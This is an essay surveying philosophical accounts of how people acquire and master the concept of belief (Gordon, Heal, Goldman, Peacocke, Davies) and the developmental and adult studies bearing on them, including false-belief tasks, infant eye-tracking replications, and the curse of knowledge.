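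Bayer thinks that children learn that beliefs aim at the truth but can be false by building on the idea of knowledge, not by simulating anyone. In one child's speech between the ages of two and three, "know" made up 48 per cent of all mental verbs, and most of its uses were in "I don't know". The earliest uses are mostly conversational, as in "Know what?", and by one estimate only about 12 per cent are genuine claims to know something. That fits Gordon's idea that children use such phrases before they understand them, and Gordon says that research on children's first words for attitudes supports his account. On Bayer's hypothesis, the child goes on to learn that knowledge comes from looking and that appearances can mislead. She also finds that some states she treated as knowledge led her to expect things that did not happen, and she needs the word "belief" to describe them.

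Gordon could perhaps accept this, because he allows the perspective from which the facts are different to be one that no real person occupies. The child's own earlier perspective might therefore do. She could recall looking for her shoes under the bed, imagine being there again with the shoes still missing, and consider her present self from that position. But Bayer's proposal would then supply the most important point, that the earlier perspective was mistaken as well as different.

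*Simulation and Knowledge of Action* (Dokic and Proust, 2002) is a collection of essays that examines whether either Goldman's theory or Gordon's can explain our understanding of minds without circularity. Proust's chapter examines whether radical simulation theories can explain how people acquire psychological concepts. Circularity is a more serious problem for an account of how people acquire a concept than for an account of what it is to have one. Davies, following Peacocke, allows that an account of what it is to have a concept may use that concept, for example by saying that having the concept of a square involves applying it to square things. But an account of how a child acquires the concept of belief cannot assume that the child already has it.

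Most of the steps in Gordon's account pass this test. The child simulates Maxi, says where the chocolate is and attaches the assertion to him. She then does the same for herself from Maxi's position, all without needing to think about beliefs. The only step that may not pass is recognizing that Maxi's claim and hers conflict. Dokic, who defends a less radical version of Gordon's account as the most convincing form of simulation theory, argues that simulation theory cannot meet an essential requirement for mastery of the concept of belief.

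Perhaps children first encounter this rivalry when they disagree with someone. A child who sees Maxi heading for the box may call out "No, it's in the cupboard!" She would not say this to someone who was only playing. Her remark is about the chocolate, so she does not need the concept of belief to make it, but she is treating Maxi's view as something to correct. When others correct her in the same way and she finds that they were right, she has reason to treat her own assertions like Maxi's. This would let Gordon explain comprehending ascription without circularity, though the child's understanding would come as much from disagreements about chocolate as from simulation.

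## The view that simulating is part of having the concept of belief

A child who calls out "No, it's in the cupboard!" is responding to what Maxi thinks by talking about the chocolate. Heal believes something similar happens whenever anyone thinks about another person's thoughts. Unlike Gordon, she allows the simulator to use the concept of belief. But she holds that having this concept requires being able to think through what others believe, so simulating is part of mastering it.

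### One ability or two

Heal thinks that theory-theorists start by assuming that knowledge of bank rates and knowledge of people's thoughts about bank rates are two separate bodies of knowledge, as separate as knowledge of bank rates and knowledge of babies. This can seem right because bank rates are out in the world, while thoughts about them are in people's heads, where they make people speak and act. Heal thinks many simulationists accept this picture too, and add only that we can manage without the body of knowledge about thoughts because we have minds of our own to experiment on.

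Heal rejects the picture. Suppose Anna is thinking about Tom's belief that the museum is shut on Monday. Heal claims that, at least in the usual case, Anna must use the same abilities she uses to judge or wonder for herself whether the museum is shut. On Heal's view, the ability to think about thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about their objects.

Heal explains this with two comparisons, the first between believing and wanting. A person may be able to ride a bicycle without being able to work out square roots, or the reverse, but nobody can have beliefs without desires or desires without beliefs. If Anna is pushing a door because she wants it to be open, she stops when she comes to believe that it is open. Heal allows that someone might, perhaps for Freudian reasons, never recognise that a particular desire had come true. But if all desires were like that, nobody would act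 intelligently, and nobody would have beliefs or desires. She concludes that believing that the door is open and wanting it to be open are two uses of a single ability to represent the door's being open.

The second comparison is closer to the case of other minds. People think about what is merely possible whenever they entertain something without affirming it, as in "If I take the bus, I'll be late." Heal can imagine a creature that copes with what is in front of it, advancing and retreating as appropriate, but never weighs its options or doubts its own judgements. She cannot make sense of a being that thinks only about possibilities, because acting requires some beliefs about how things actually are. Such a being couldn't act and so wouldn't be a person. Thought about the possible is therefore an extension of thought about the actual.

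Judging that something is so and wondering whether it is also tend to lead to corresponding thoughts. If judging that Monday is a public holiday leads Anna to judge that the museum is shut, then wondering "What if Monday is a public holiday?" will probably lead her to "Then the museum will be shut." If it didn't, Heal asks, what would justify saying that this was what she was wondering about?

Heal makes the same claim about thoughts about other people's thoughts. A thinker could have no such thoughts, but anyone who does have them uses the ability to think about what the other people are thinking about, together with some extra sophistication.

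A theory-theorist can accept part of this view. Nobody can think that Tom believes the museum is shut without being able to think about museums, because specifying that belief requires the concept of a museum. The theory-theorist and Heal disagree about how Anna then works out what Tom will think or do as a result of his belief.

### What a theory would have to contain

Suppose Tom wants to see a painting this weekend or on Monday. He believes that it hangs in the museum, that the museum is closed on public holidays, and that Monday is a public holiday. Anna predicts that he will go this weekend.

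Heal concedes that Anna needs general notions such as belief, desire and perception, and that she knows in outline how they interact, for instance that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. Gordon wants to require much less extra sophistication than this. But Heal denies that Anna has a theory from which she could work out what these particular beliefs will lead to, given this particular desire. On Heal's view, Anna can get from the four attitudes to a conclusion about the weekend only by entertaining Tom's thoughts herself and following them through.

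The theory-theorist might fill the gap with more laws. One could be that people who believe that Monday is a public holiday, and that museums shut on public holidays, believe that museums shut on Monday. But Anna would need a law like this for every subject she knows anything about. Her psychological theory would then contain a second copy of everything else she knows, with "people believe that" attached to each item. The theorist might instead use a single law, that people tend to believe what follows from their other beliefs. But Anna can't apply it until she has worked out what follows, and to do that she has to think about museums and holidays.

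The single law seems to be the theorist's better choice, but in choosing it the theorist concedes a good deal to Heal. Anna would be using a psychological law, but she would rely mostly on her own reasoning about the museum.

Heal's complaint about background knowledge strengthens the point. She objects that theory-theorists credit small children with solving problems that have defeated professional theorists. Her chief example is the frame problem, which researchers in artificial intelligence ran into. A reasoner has to use whatever is relevant among all the things it knows, without checking each of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple case. Someone who knows that Little Jimmy is happy every time he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, can infer that he is happy without simulating anything. Yet she would drop the rule at once if Jimmy had found the dollar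 while looking for the hundred he had lost. The encyclopedia suggests that people notice such exceptions by putting themselves in Jimmy's place. If so, they rely on simulation to tell when the rule applies, even when they seem only to be applying it.

A theory-theorist could answer that people may tacitly know a solution that nobody has written down, just as they tacitly know the grammar of their language. But simulationists don't need to assume this extra knowledge. Anna already takes account of background facts when she plans her own weekend, however she manages it, and she can do the same when she simulates Tom.

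Heal's other reason concerns content, which is what a thought represents. Tom's belief that the museum is shut is the belief it is, and explains his behaviour, because of what it is about. To think about thoughts without thinking about their objects, we would have to identify them by something else, such as the shape of a sentence in the head. Heal doubts that anyone does this now. She may be asking too much of her opponents, because a psychological law can identify beliefs by their content. An example is "Someone who believes that p, and that if p then q, will tend to believe that q". Heal offers her point only as a line of thought worth pursuing. She is also sympathetic to the stronger thesis that no future science could remove the need to simulate, but she doesn't claim to have made it plausible.

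### The sushi and the drug

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Heal restricts simulation to states that have content and that lead to one another in a rationally intelligible way. Suppose Mary wants sushi and believes that she can order some by calling Yama Sushi. Anna can simulate Mary by imagining the same desire and belief and deciding to call. A drug's effect on Mary's mood can't be simulated in this sense, because the drug doesn't give her a reason for the mood. Anna could learn about the effect by taking the drug herself, but that would not count as simulating Mary.

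Heal (2003), in *Simulation, Theory and Content*, therefore advises philosophers and psychologists to stop opposing simulation to theory and to ask which tasks each is suited to. She aims to explain only how adults predict someone's thoughts and actions from states they already know about, not how they learn about those states from the person's behaviour or surroundings. So even if she is right about the telephone call, she has not explained how Anna knows that Mary wants sushi. Someone who could perfectly predict what people would think and do given their beliefs, but could never tell from their behaviour which beliefs they had, would have only part of the concept of belief.

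The restriction to rational connections is harder to draw than it looks from the two examples. Suppose Tom has watched a coin land heads five times in a row and is sure the next toss will be tails. His expectation has content and he could give a reason for it, but a bad one. Anna may be inclined to expect tails too, and so predict his bet correctly by simulating him. If Heal means that the connection must really be rational, she excludes a case in which simulation works. If she means only that it must make sense to the people who think that way, the boundary depends on how people happen to think, which is a question for psychologists. Stich and Nichols raised the question of rationality in 1997. Heal (2003), in *Co-Cognition and Off-Line Simulation*, replies to other parts of their paper but does not fully discuss this one.

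### How much an armchair argument can settle

The same essay separates two claims that people make under the name "simulation". One is about people's abilities, specifically how thinking about thoughts is related to thinking about the objects of those thoughts. The other is that the machinery inside people can run off-line. Heal takes the claim about machinery to be an ordinary empirical hypothesis, but thinks we can assess the claim about abilities largely a priori, by reflecting on what those abilities are.

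Heal's example is thought about possibilities. Neuroscientists might discover that different areas of the brain are active when Anna wonders "What if the museum is shut?" and when she judges that it is. Heal grants that this could count against the hypothesis that hypothetical thinking runs the ordinary machinery off-line. But she thinks it couldn't show that Anna had two separate theories, one about what is actual and another about what is possible, because that idea makes no sense. Heal would say the same if the brain handled Tom's thoughts and Anna's in different places.

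Her confidence varies. In 1994 she put the question "towards the a priori end" of the spectrum and did not claim to have proved her answer. She allowed that experiments could support the hypothesis, fill in its details or cast doubt on the whole scheme of everyday psychological concepts. In a 1998 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, she called it "an a priori truth" that simulation has a substantial role in understanding people.

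The bolder statement is defensible only if "simulation" is understood in a weak sense. It is close to a priori that Anna must be able to think about museums in order to think about Tom's belief about one, but theory-theorists don't dispute this. The claim that she must follow his thoughts through in order to predict him is much more interesting. The single law about what people infer gives this claim some support, but that support depends on what people can actually learn and store, which reflection alone doesn't settle.

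Conceptual arguments are also limited in what they can show about minds themselves. Gertler (2004), in *Simulation theory on conceptual grounds*, gives such an argument for a simulationist account of how we conceive of mental states. She takes it to support a simulationist account of how we attribute mental states too, since we use that conception in attributing them. But she points out that our concepts and practices might embody a mistaken view of the mental. Heal likewise says she is describing how ordinary people think about thoughts, not what thoughts are like in themselves.

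### Turning Quine's performance into a definition

On Heal's view, anyone who has the concept of belief must be able to simulate. A simulationist could go further and use simulation to explain what the concept is. This would develop Quine's suggestion that reporting a belief is a kind of dramatic performance.

Quine was describing a practice. To turn it into an account of a concept, one needs what Peacocke calls a possession condition, which specifies what a thinker must be like in order to have thoughts containing that concept. Speaks (2004), in *Peacocke on self-knowledge, consciousness, and concept-possession*, illustrates the idea with the concept expressed by "and". To have it, a person must find it compelling to move from "it is raining" and "it is cold" to "it is raining and it is cold", and back again to each of the two. Someone who felt no such pull would not be thinking about *and*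 at all. It is less obvious, as Speaks says, that the concept of belief has a condition of this kind, but in 1992 Peacocke proposed one. In simplified form, it has two clauses:

1. When Anna consciously judges that the museum is shut, she finds "I believe that the museum is shut" compelling, and finds it so because she has made that judgement.
2. When she judges that Tom believes that the museum is shut, she commits herself to his being in a state with the same functional role as the state she would be in if she believed it.

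A state's functional role is the part it plays in producing a person's other thoughts and actions. Davies notes that Anna does not need to know what this role is; she needs only to claim that Tom's state has the same role as hers. Peacocke can also answer Wittgenstein's remark about five o'clock on the sun, because he explains what it means to be in the same state as Anna.

Davies's simulationist account keeps Peacocke's first clause but changes the second. In Davies's version, Anna commits herself to the claim that if she simulated Tom, she would judge that the museum is shut. Davies thus uses simulation to extend the concept of belief from Anna's own case to Tom's, whereas Peacocke uses sameness of functional role.

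### An honest simulation with the wrong result

Tom's trip to the museum shows that the two clauses can give different results. Tom knows that the museum shuts on public holidays and that Monday is a public holiday, and Anna knows that he knows both. She imagines being in his position, thinks it through and judges that the museum is shut on Monday. But suppose that Tom has never put the two facts together. He has arranged to meet a friend there on Monday and would say, if asked, that the museum was open.

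Anna started from beliefs that Tom has and reasoned correctly from them, but "Tom believes that the museum is shut on Monday" is still false.

| | Peacocke's clause | The variant that Davies sketches |
|---|---|---|
| What Anna commits herself to | Tom is in a state with the same functional role as her own belief that the museum is shut on Monday would have | If she simulated Tom, she would judge within the simulation that the museum is shut on Monday |
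| Whether this holds | No, since nothing in Tom is keeping him away from the museum | Yes |
| Whether Tom believes that the museum is shut on Monday | No | No |

On Peacocke's clause, the commitment fails when the judgement is false, as it should, but on the variant Anna meets her commitment even though her judgement is false. The commitment can also fail when the judgement is true, as with "Tom believes that the museum is open on Monday", which commits her to a result that her simulation doesn't give.

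Deonna and Nanay, in *A Plea for an Epistemological Turn*, describe the philosopher Adam Morton's distinction between two ways of simulating. In co-cognition, a term they connect with Heal, the simulator takes on the other person's problem and solves it with her own resources. In modelling, which they connect with Gordon, she tries to think it through as the other person would. A modeller could simulate Tom better by allowing for his oversight, if she knew that he was prone to this kind of lapse. But Anna has no reason to expect one here. She will correct herself once she hears about his arrangement with his friend, because that gives her new evidence about what he believes.

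All methods of finding things out sometimes fail, but simulation's failures matter here because the method is supposed to be part of a possession condition. Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, a review of the book in which Peacocke presented his theory, explains that what a concept stands for must be whatever makes the practices in its possession condition correct. For "and", this is the rule that makes "it is raining and it is cold" true when both parts are true and false otherwise, because that rule makes the compelling inferences valid. If the condition for "believes" mentions simulating people and attributing the result, then the word must stand for something that makes those attributions correct. Tom would then "believe" that the museum is shut, and the word would no longer mean what we mean by it.

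Ludwig himself thinks this requirement is a little too strict. An experience of seeing something red can be a good basis for judging that it is red without guaranteeing that it is. He suggests requiring only that the practices be rational. A simulationist could welcome this, since Anna's attribution was rational given what she knew.

The weaker requirement does not give the simulationist all she needs. Tom has excellent reason to believe that the museum is shut on Monday, so if Anna's simulations were guiding her use of the concept of what someone has good reason to believe, her answer would be right as well as rational. The practice of simulating fits that concept at least as well as it fits the concept of belief. Something else has to explain why "believes" expresses the concept of belief rather than the concept of having good reason to believe.

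None of this refutes Heal, who claims that mastering the concept of belief requires the ability to simulate. She does not say that what Anna would think in Tom's place settles what Tom believes. People also make mistakes when they reason about possibilities, but nobody concludes that thinking about what might happen is unrelated to thinking about what does happen.

### An ideal simulator

Davies defends his suggested repair, an appeal to ideal simulation, by pointing out that rival accounts idealise too. His main example is radical interpretation, which he associates with Donald Davidson and Dennett. On this approach, Tom believes that the museum is shut if attributing that belief to him contributes to the interpretation that makes the best possible sense of his whole life and conduct. An actual interpreter sees only snippets of his life, so she sometimes gets him wrong. The account thus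 sets a standard for interpreters and explains why ordinary ones sometimes fall short of it. Davies asks whether an account based on ideal simulation could do the same.

Whether the ideal simulator gets Tom right depends on what she is ideal at. If she is an ideal reasoner who starts from Tom's beliefs, she will put the two facts together faster than Anna did and be just as wrong about him. If she is a perfect copy of Tom, lapses included, she will get him right. But then we have to say what makes her a perfect copy. We could say that she has exactly his beliefs, or that each of her states has the same functional role as one of his. The second answer relies on sameness of role, as Peacocke's clause does.

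Only the first of these answers is circular, and circularity alone doesn't rule it out, since a possession condition may use the concept it describes. But citing a commitment to agree with a simulator who believes whatever Tom believes doesn't explain what mastering the concept involves. Circularity is more damaging if ideal simulation is meant to explain what beliefs themselves are, since we would already need to know what a belief is to understand the explanation.

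Davies also considers an analogy with moving through space. Perhaps "it is raining in Lisbon" commits Anna to thinking she would find rain if she went there, and "Tom believes that it is raining" commits her to thinking she would find a belief if she went to Tom in imagination. But a trip to Lisbon would bring her to the rain itself, whereas simulating Tom produces a second state in her, which might not match his.

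So Peacocke's clause seems the better definition, although simulation still explains a lot. Anna commits herself to the claim that Tom is in a state with a certain role, though she may be unable to say what that role is. When she wants to know what difference such a state will make, she can suppose that the museum is shut and see what she goes on to think and decide. Peacocke's clause defines what she is claiming about Tom, and Heal's extended ability explains how she understands the claim well enough to use it. This combination is less ambitious than the one Quine's remark suggested, but the mistake about Monday doesn't refute it.

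### Thinking of someone as another "I"

Gordon's argument that to represent a mind is to represent another "I" would give simulation a deeper role. The Stanford Encyclopedia presents the argument in two steps. Thinking of something as having a mind means thinking of it as a subject, or "I", and thinking of it as another "I" means thinking of it as something whose place one might take in imagination. The argument does not depend on simulation being reliable, so mistakes like Anna's don't count against it.

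Someone might object that people can imagine being almost anything, including Dennett's suspension bridge, and nobody thinks bridges have minds. The encyclopedia replies that people can also fancifully represent a bridge as having a mind. When Anna pretends to be a bridge that dreads the wind, she both imagines being the bridge and represents it as having a mind, so the example fits the argument.

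The doubt raised in the encyclopedia about whether the argument matters for everyday prediction does not undermine Gordon's conclusion that nobody could represent mental states as such without the capacity to simulate. To challenge that conclusion, one has to deny a step in his argument.

The second step looks weaker than the first. A woman who could not project herself into anyone could still see Tom set off for the museum on Monday and judge that he is in the state she would be in if she believed it was open. She could add that she might have made the same mistake. It is hard to deny that she would be thinking of him as a subject like herself. She would grasp that Tom could be in the same state as she could, which Peacocke's second clause requires, but the clause does not require her to imagine anything. Gordon could reply that she already puts herself in Tom's place when she thinks that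 she might have made his mistake. But then putting oneself in his place would no longer mean running a simulation, and theory-theorists could accept the argument too.

Gordon's argument is stronger for feelings than for beliefs. Suppose the woman knew everything about what causes pain and what pain makes people do, but couldn't conceive of it hurting anyone except herself. We would naturally say that she didn't fully understand what she was attributing to others when she said they were in pain. Believing that the museum is open doesn't have to feel like anything, so her understanding of Tom's belief has no similar gap.

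## What studies of children and of adult errors show

Children should be able to simulate others before they have the concept of belief if simulating helps them acquire it, but only afterwards if simulating requires it. The four accounts of mastery therefore lead to different predictions about children, some more definite than others.

| Account | What develops first | What would count against it |
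|---|---|---|
| Theory-theory | Principles about belief, which children then apply to themselves and others alike | Children who recognise their own false beliefs long before other people's |
| Goldman | The ability to recognise one's own mental states | Children who find their own present states as hard to report as other people's |
| Gordon | Successful simulation, without the concept of belief | Children who never allow for other people's mistakes until they can talk about beliefs |
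| Heal | Neither, since the concept and the ability to think a belief through belong together | People who attribute beliefs but cannot work out where those beliefs would lead |

Experimenters cannot observe a concept directly, so they observe how children point, answer and look, and then must decide whether a child could have done the same without the concept of belief.

### Passing and failing

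In Wimmer and Perner's 1983 study, children followed two stories like Maxi's. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57 per cent of the four- to six-year-olds and 86 per cent of the six- to nine-year-olds.

Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used the Sally-Anne version of the false-belief task in 1985. Of 27 typically developing children, 23 pointed to where Sally had left her marble, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome but only 4 of 20 autistic children. Gordon and Goldman both cite this study, and Davies explains that it appeals to simulationists because autistic children tend to be poor at pretend play and simulating someone is a kind of pretence. But the result fits Leslie's view equally well, since he thinks that both pretence and the understanding of belief depend on metarepresentation.

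The result also looks less general than it once did. In a dissertation on early theory of mind, Zimmer notes that at least some autistic children passed in each of these studies, and that several researchers have found that autistic adults do as well as other adults when asked directly about people's thoughts. She also cites a 2019 review by Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau, who point to failures to reproduce the most influential findings. A general deficit may not exist, so neither side can rely much on it.

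A child could pass a false-belief test without having the concept of belief, because she might have noticed only that people go back to where they left things. A child who has the concept might still fail. In 2003, Boaz Keysar and colleagues had adults hide a roll of tape in a bag and then follow instructions from someone who did not know what was in it. When this person asked them to move "the tape", meaning a cassette that both could see, most of them reached for the bag at least once. These adults had the concept of belief but did not use it in time.

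Josef Perner and Deborrah Howes told children a story in which a boy called John is in the park and has a false belief about where some chocolates are. The children correctly said where John thought the chocolates were. The experimenters then asked what he would say if someone went to the park and asked him, "Do you know where the chocolates are?" Many of the children said he would answer "No". Perner and Howes argue that simulationists cannot easily explain this, because a child simulating John would be sure of where the chocolates were.

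Davies suspects that the question made it harder for the child to imagine being John, because it invites her to imagine walking to the park and talking to him. The word "know" may also have confused her, since John cannot know that the chocolates are somewhere they aren't. Davies would rather have asked how John would answer "Where are the chocolates?"

His objection protects simulation theory, but the children's answer still bears on whether they have mastered the concept of false belief. Mastering it requires understanding that a false belief looks like a fact to the person who has it. These children passed the usual test without showing that they understood this.

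### One's own past mistakes

Comparing what children say about themselves with what they say about others ought to be a good test of Goldman's view. In a task Gopnik and Janet Astington used in 1988, a child sees a Smarties tube and says there are sweets in it. The experimenter opens it to reveal pencils, closes it and asks her what she thought was inside before it was opened. Many three-year-olds say "pencils".

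Davies reports Gopnik and Wellman's claim that the same children fail both this task and tasks about other people's false beliefs. Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson pooled 178 false-belief studies in 2001 and likewise found that children did about equally well with their own false beliefs and with other people's. Theory-theorists expect this result, and it seems to count against Goldman's view that self-knowledge comes first.

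Harris replies that the question is about a past belief. Introspection detects only present states, and the child now believes there are pencils in the tube. To recover her earlier belief, she has to set aside her present one, just as she would to simulate someone else, so a simulationist should expect the two tasks to be equally hard.

The reply works, but it also means that the task cannot support Goldman, who needs a comparison in the present tense. Young children report their current thoughts accurately, but Gordon's ascent routine would explain that too. An experimenter also cannot ask a child to identify a false belief she currently holds, since she takes all her present beliefs to be true.

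Gopnik and Wellman's second finding is a bigger problem for simulationists. Children who misreport their own past beliefs can often report their past desires and perceptions correctly. In *Against simulation*, Saxe (2005) makes a similar point about how children understand other people. Two-year-olds reason accurately about someone who wants or sees something different from what they do, but they can't reason accurately about someone who believes something different until at least a year later. Because children have had both beliefs and desires all along, Saxe concludes that their command of the concepts must be changing.

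A simulationist can answer that beliefs are harder to simulate than desires. A child imagining that she wants broccoli only has to change what she wants, but to imagine being Maxi she has to treat as fact something she knows is untrue. Yet two-year-olds already do this in games, as when they pretend a banana is a telephone. The simulationist therefore has to say that the hard part is keeping up the pretence while answering a serious question about where someone will go. That is plausible, but it attributes the children's progress to self-control rather than imagination.

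Adults don't always explain their own actions better than they explain other people's. Saxe describes work from the late 1960s by the social psychologist Daryl Bem, who found that people explaining their own actions often made the same errors as observers who had only read about those actions. Bem concluded that people use the same causal theory to explain their own actions and other people's. Goldman can accept this finding, because he claims that introspection detects a person's mental states, not what causes her to act.

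The comparison between self and other comes closer to testing mastery of the concept of belief than the Maxi task does. It requires a child to apply the word "think" to herself as well as to others, and to accept that what she thought was false. Children learn to attribute false beliefs to themselves and to others at around the same age, which fits the idea that they have a single concept of belief. But the two abilities might improve together for another reason, such as children learning to hold back an answer they know to be true.

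### Infants who look ahead

For twenty years after Wimmer and Perner's study, the evidence suggested that children begin to take other people's false beliefs into account at about four. Psychologists then began to measure where children looked instead of asking them questions.

In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 56 infants aged 15 months an actor who hid a toy in one of two boxes. In scenes where the toy then moved to the other box without her seeing, the infants looked longer when she reached for the box where it really was, as if they had expected her to reach for the other one. Two years later, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra showed 20 two-year-olds a film in which a puppet takes a ball away while an actor's back is turned. Just before the actor reached for the ball, 17 of the children looked first towards the place where she would wrongly expect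 it.

These results fit Leslie's view that the concept of belief is innate. They also fit Gordon's view, since the infants seemed to allow for mistakes long before they could talk about them. DeChant (2010) argued in *Mindreading, Language and Simulation* that they were a problem for Goldman. A simulator has to keep her own beliefs out of the simulation, which takes inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a response that comes naturally. Goldman himself explains children's progress between three and four by the growth of this ability, so he should expect younger children to fail, but they appeared to succeed. Goldman and Jordan's suggestion that infants merely imagine the world from another's perspective does not obviously help, because even that requires them to set aside what they know.

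DeChant's argument depended on the infant studies, and many of those have since proved hard to replicate. In *Action Anticipation Based on an Agent's Epistemic State in Toddlers and Adults*, their plan for a large joint study, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues describe a survey by Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy of 65 published and unpublished studies. Failed and partial replications outnumbered successful ones for every method. In several of the studies that measured anticipatory looking, many participants did not look ahead even in the warm-up scenes, where nobody had a false belief.

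Two laboratories repeated Southgate's experiment, with some of the original researchers taking part. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) reports that the film did not reliably lead two-year-olds to predict what the actor would do. The researchers concluded that the original result can no longer count as evidence for theory of mind in infants, but that their own result is not evidence against it.

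Kaltefleiter (2022) found a more puzzling pattern in another large replication. The children did better than chance in one false-belief condition and worse than chance in another. A child who was following the actor's beliefs should have done well in both. A child whose gaze was drawn to a particular place for some other reason would do well whenever that place was the right answer.

Some newer results are positive. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, tested 118 toddlers aged 15 months with characters whose false beliefs about a toy's location kept their actions from turning out well. The toddlers evaluated the characters by what they meant to do rather than by what happened. If this result holds up, toddlers are sensitive to something about what others have and haven't seen. But judging that someone meant well falls short of judging that she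 believed something false.

### The bear, the mouse and the tunnel

The ManyBabies 2 consortium includes researchers who obtained the original infant results and researchers who failed to reproduce them. They began with something simpler than false belief, asking whether toddlers distinguish a person who knows where something is from one who doesn't.

Participants watched cartoons of a bear chasing a mouse. The mouse runs into a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, comes out at one of its two exits and hides in the box beside it. The bear follows and is out of sight for a few seconds. Anyone who understands his goal should look towards the exit near the mouse. Participants saw four such scenes before the test. In the test scene, the mouse hides in one box and then switches to the other, and the bear either watches this or is behind a door and sees none of it. He then enters the tunnel, and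 the picture freezes for four seconds while the eye-tracker records where participants are looking.

Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) reported the results in a preprint under the same title as the plan. They analysed 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. The coefficients in the manuscript, which Zimmer includes in her dissertation, imply roughly these shares of looking time for the exit near the mouse:

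| | Bear saw where the mouse went | Bear did not see |
|---|---|---|
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |
| Adults | 58% | 38% |

The adults distinguished clearly between the two bears. The toddlers' looking also differed between the two conditions, but in the wrong direction. They looked more towards the mouse's exit when the bear could not have known where the mouse was. None of the accounts predicts this. Toddlers who credited the bear with their own knowledge should have looked towards that exit equally in both conditions.

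Zimmer suspects that the design of the cartoons explains the result. The bear was away for less time when he saw the mouse change boxes than when he missed it, and the scenes had many steps to keep track of. The eye movements suggest another possibility, that toddlers absorbed in the mouse may not notice whether the bear is watching. While the mouse was changing boxes, adults glanced back and forth between bear and mouse nearly twice as often as toddlers did.

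The researchers had said in advance that a negative result would not show that toddlers fail to track what others know. They leave open whether the toddlers lacked the ability or only failed to display it. A positive result would not have shown that toddlers understand false beliefs, because someone can distinguish knowledge from ignorance without any concept of false belief. The consortium now plans further studies across many laboratories, according to *Is implicit Theory of Mind a robust cognitive phenomenon?*, a project description from the German research funder DFG.

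Researchers have also looked for an early grasp of knowledge in how toddlers respond to the words "knows" and "thinks". Zimmer and her colleagues tested 199 children at 27 months and 131 at 36 months. The children saw two characters point out different boxes, while a narrator said that one "knows" the object is in there and the other "thinks" so. At both ages, the children preferred to look at the box of the character who "knows". After the narrator asked where the object was, they preferred the other box, but less strongly. The children evidently heard a difference between the words. They might have taken "knows" only as a sign that a character was worth trusting, which would fit Gordon's view that children use such words before they understand them.

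### Tracking what others believe without the concept of belief

Even if some of the infant results hold up, they wouldn't show that infants have the concept of belief, because infants may reach the same answers in a simpler way. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed one such way in 2009 and later developed it into a "minimal theory of mind".

This account replaces belief with two simpler notions. A person *encounters* an object when it is near enough and nothing hides it from her. She *registers* the object at the place where she last encountered it. An infant who understands this and can identify a person's goal can predict that the person will act as if the object were where that person registers it. Maxi last encountered his chocolate in the box, so he registers it there and will go there. The infant can predict this correctly without thinking about how the world seems to Maxi.

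Registration connects a person, an object and a place. Beliefs cover much more, including what a thing is and whether two things are the same. Apperly and Butterfill therefore predict that someone who relies on registration will fail to predict what people do when they are mistaken about identity. Jason Low and Joseph Watts tested this in 2013 with an object that was blue on one side and red on the other, so that a person who saw one side at a time would take it for two objects. Children and adults looked in anticipation to the right place when an actor was wrong about where something was, but not when he was wrong about how many objects there were. The adults had no trouble when the experimenters asked the question in words.

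This is the result Apperly and Butterfill need, but it comes from the same kind of looking measures whose results have replicated poorly. Schuwerk and colleagues also list other studies in which young children seemed to understand how a thing appears to someone else. So the limit remains an attractive hypothesis.

On this proposal, an infant would apply principles about what people do, as in theory-theory, but would have no concept of belief, as in Gordon's account. Theory-theorists about mastery put the principles and the concept together. The proposal also offers a rival to Gordon's explanation of his best evidence. His "as if" facts can serve the same purpose as registrations, but they are less restricted, because an observer can add the "as if" fact that there are two objects as easily as the "as if" fact that the treasure is still in its old place. If early understanding really does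 fail when the mistake is about identity, Gordon would have to explain why.

Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) describe a path from this early ability to the concept of belief. They think that infants and toddlers first respond to mistaken people while interacting with them face to face, which gives them a practical understanding of belief. Preschool children then learn to "confront" two perspectives with each other and judge them. They understand that a belief can misrepresent the world only after they can do this. This is close to what Gordon needs when a child calls out to Maxi that the chocolate is in the cupboard, and it places the missing step at the same point. It would also explain why toddlers do badly on tasks where they watch cartoon bears, since they don't interact with the bears. But the replication failures that Kulke and Rakoczy counted include experiments in which children do interact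 with someone.

### Adults who forget what others don't know

Adults have the concept of belief, so their mistakes can reveal how they use it. Saxe grants that simulation theory easily explains the curse of knowledge, the tendency to credit others with knowledge that only we have. If we understand others by feeding adjusted inputs into our own minds, we will sometimes adjust them too little.

Susan Birch and Paul Bloom found the effect in a version of the Maxi task for adults in 2007. Participants read that someone moved a girl's violin while she was out, and estimated how likely she was to look for it in each of several containers. Those who knew which container held the violin gave that container a higher probability, at least when they could think of a reason she might look there. Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt repeated the experiment several times with many more people and found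 a much smaller effect.

Nicholas Epley and colleagues reported in 2004 that such errors increase when people have to hurry and decrease when they have a reason to be accurate. This fits the idea that we start from our own view and then correct it. But we could produce the same pattern by reasoning from a theory that others know what we know, so the result doesn't settle the matter. It does show that people can have the concept and still often fail to apply it.

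### Errors that simulation seems not to predict

Stich and Nichols looked for mistakes that a simulator should not make. If we predict others from stored information about people, our predictions should be wrong wherever that information is missing or wrong. They call this *cognitive penetrability*. A simulator doesn't need the information, so quirks that people share but don't know about should show up in her simulations.

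Stich and Nichols's best-known example is an experiment by Ellen Langer in which office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar. Some chose their ticket and others were handed one. When Langer's helper later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had been handed one asked for about two dollars on average, and those who had chosen asked for almost nine. Stich and Nichols argue that people who only hear about the experiment don't expect this difference, although they would presumably have asked for the nine dollars themselves if they had chosen a ticket. *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, also by Stich and Nichols, addresses Heal's criticisms of this line of argument.

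Simulation theorists usually reply that the people simulating started from the wrong inputs. Reading that somebody picked a ticket is not much like picking one, so the simulation may never have included whatever makes a chosen ticket feel special.

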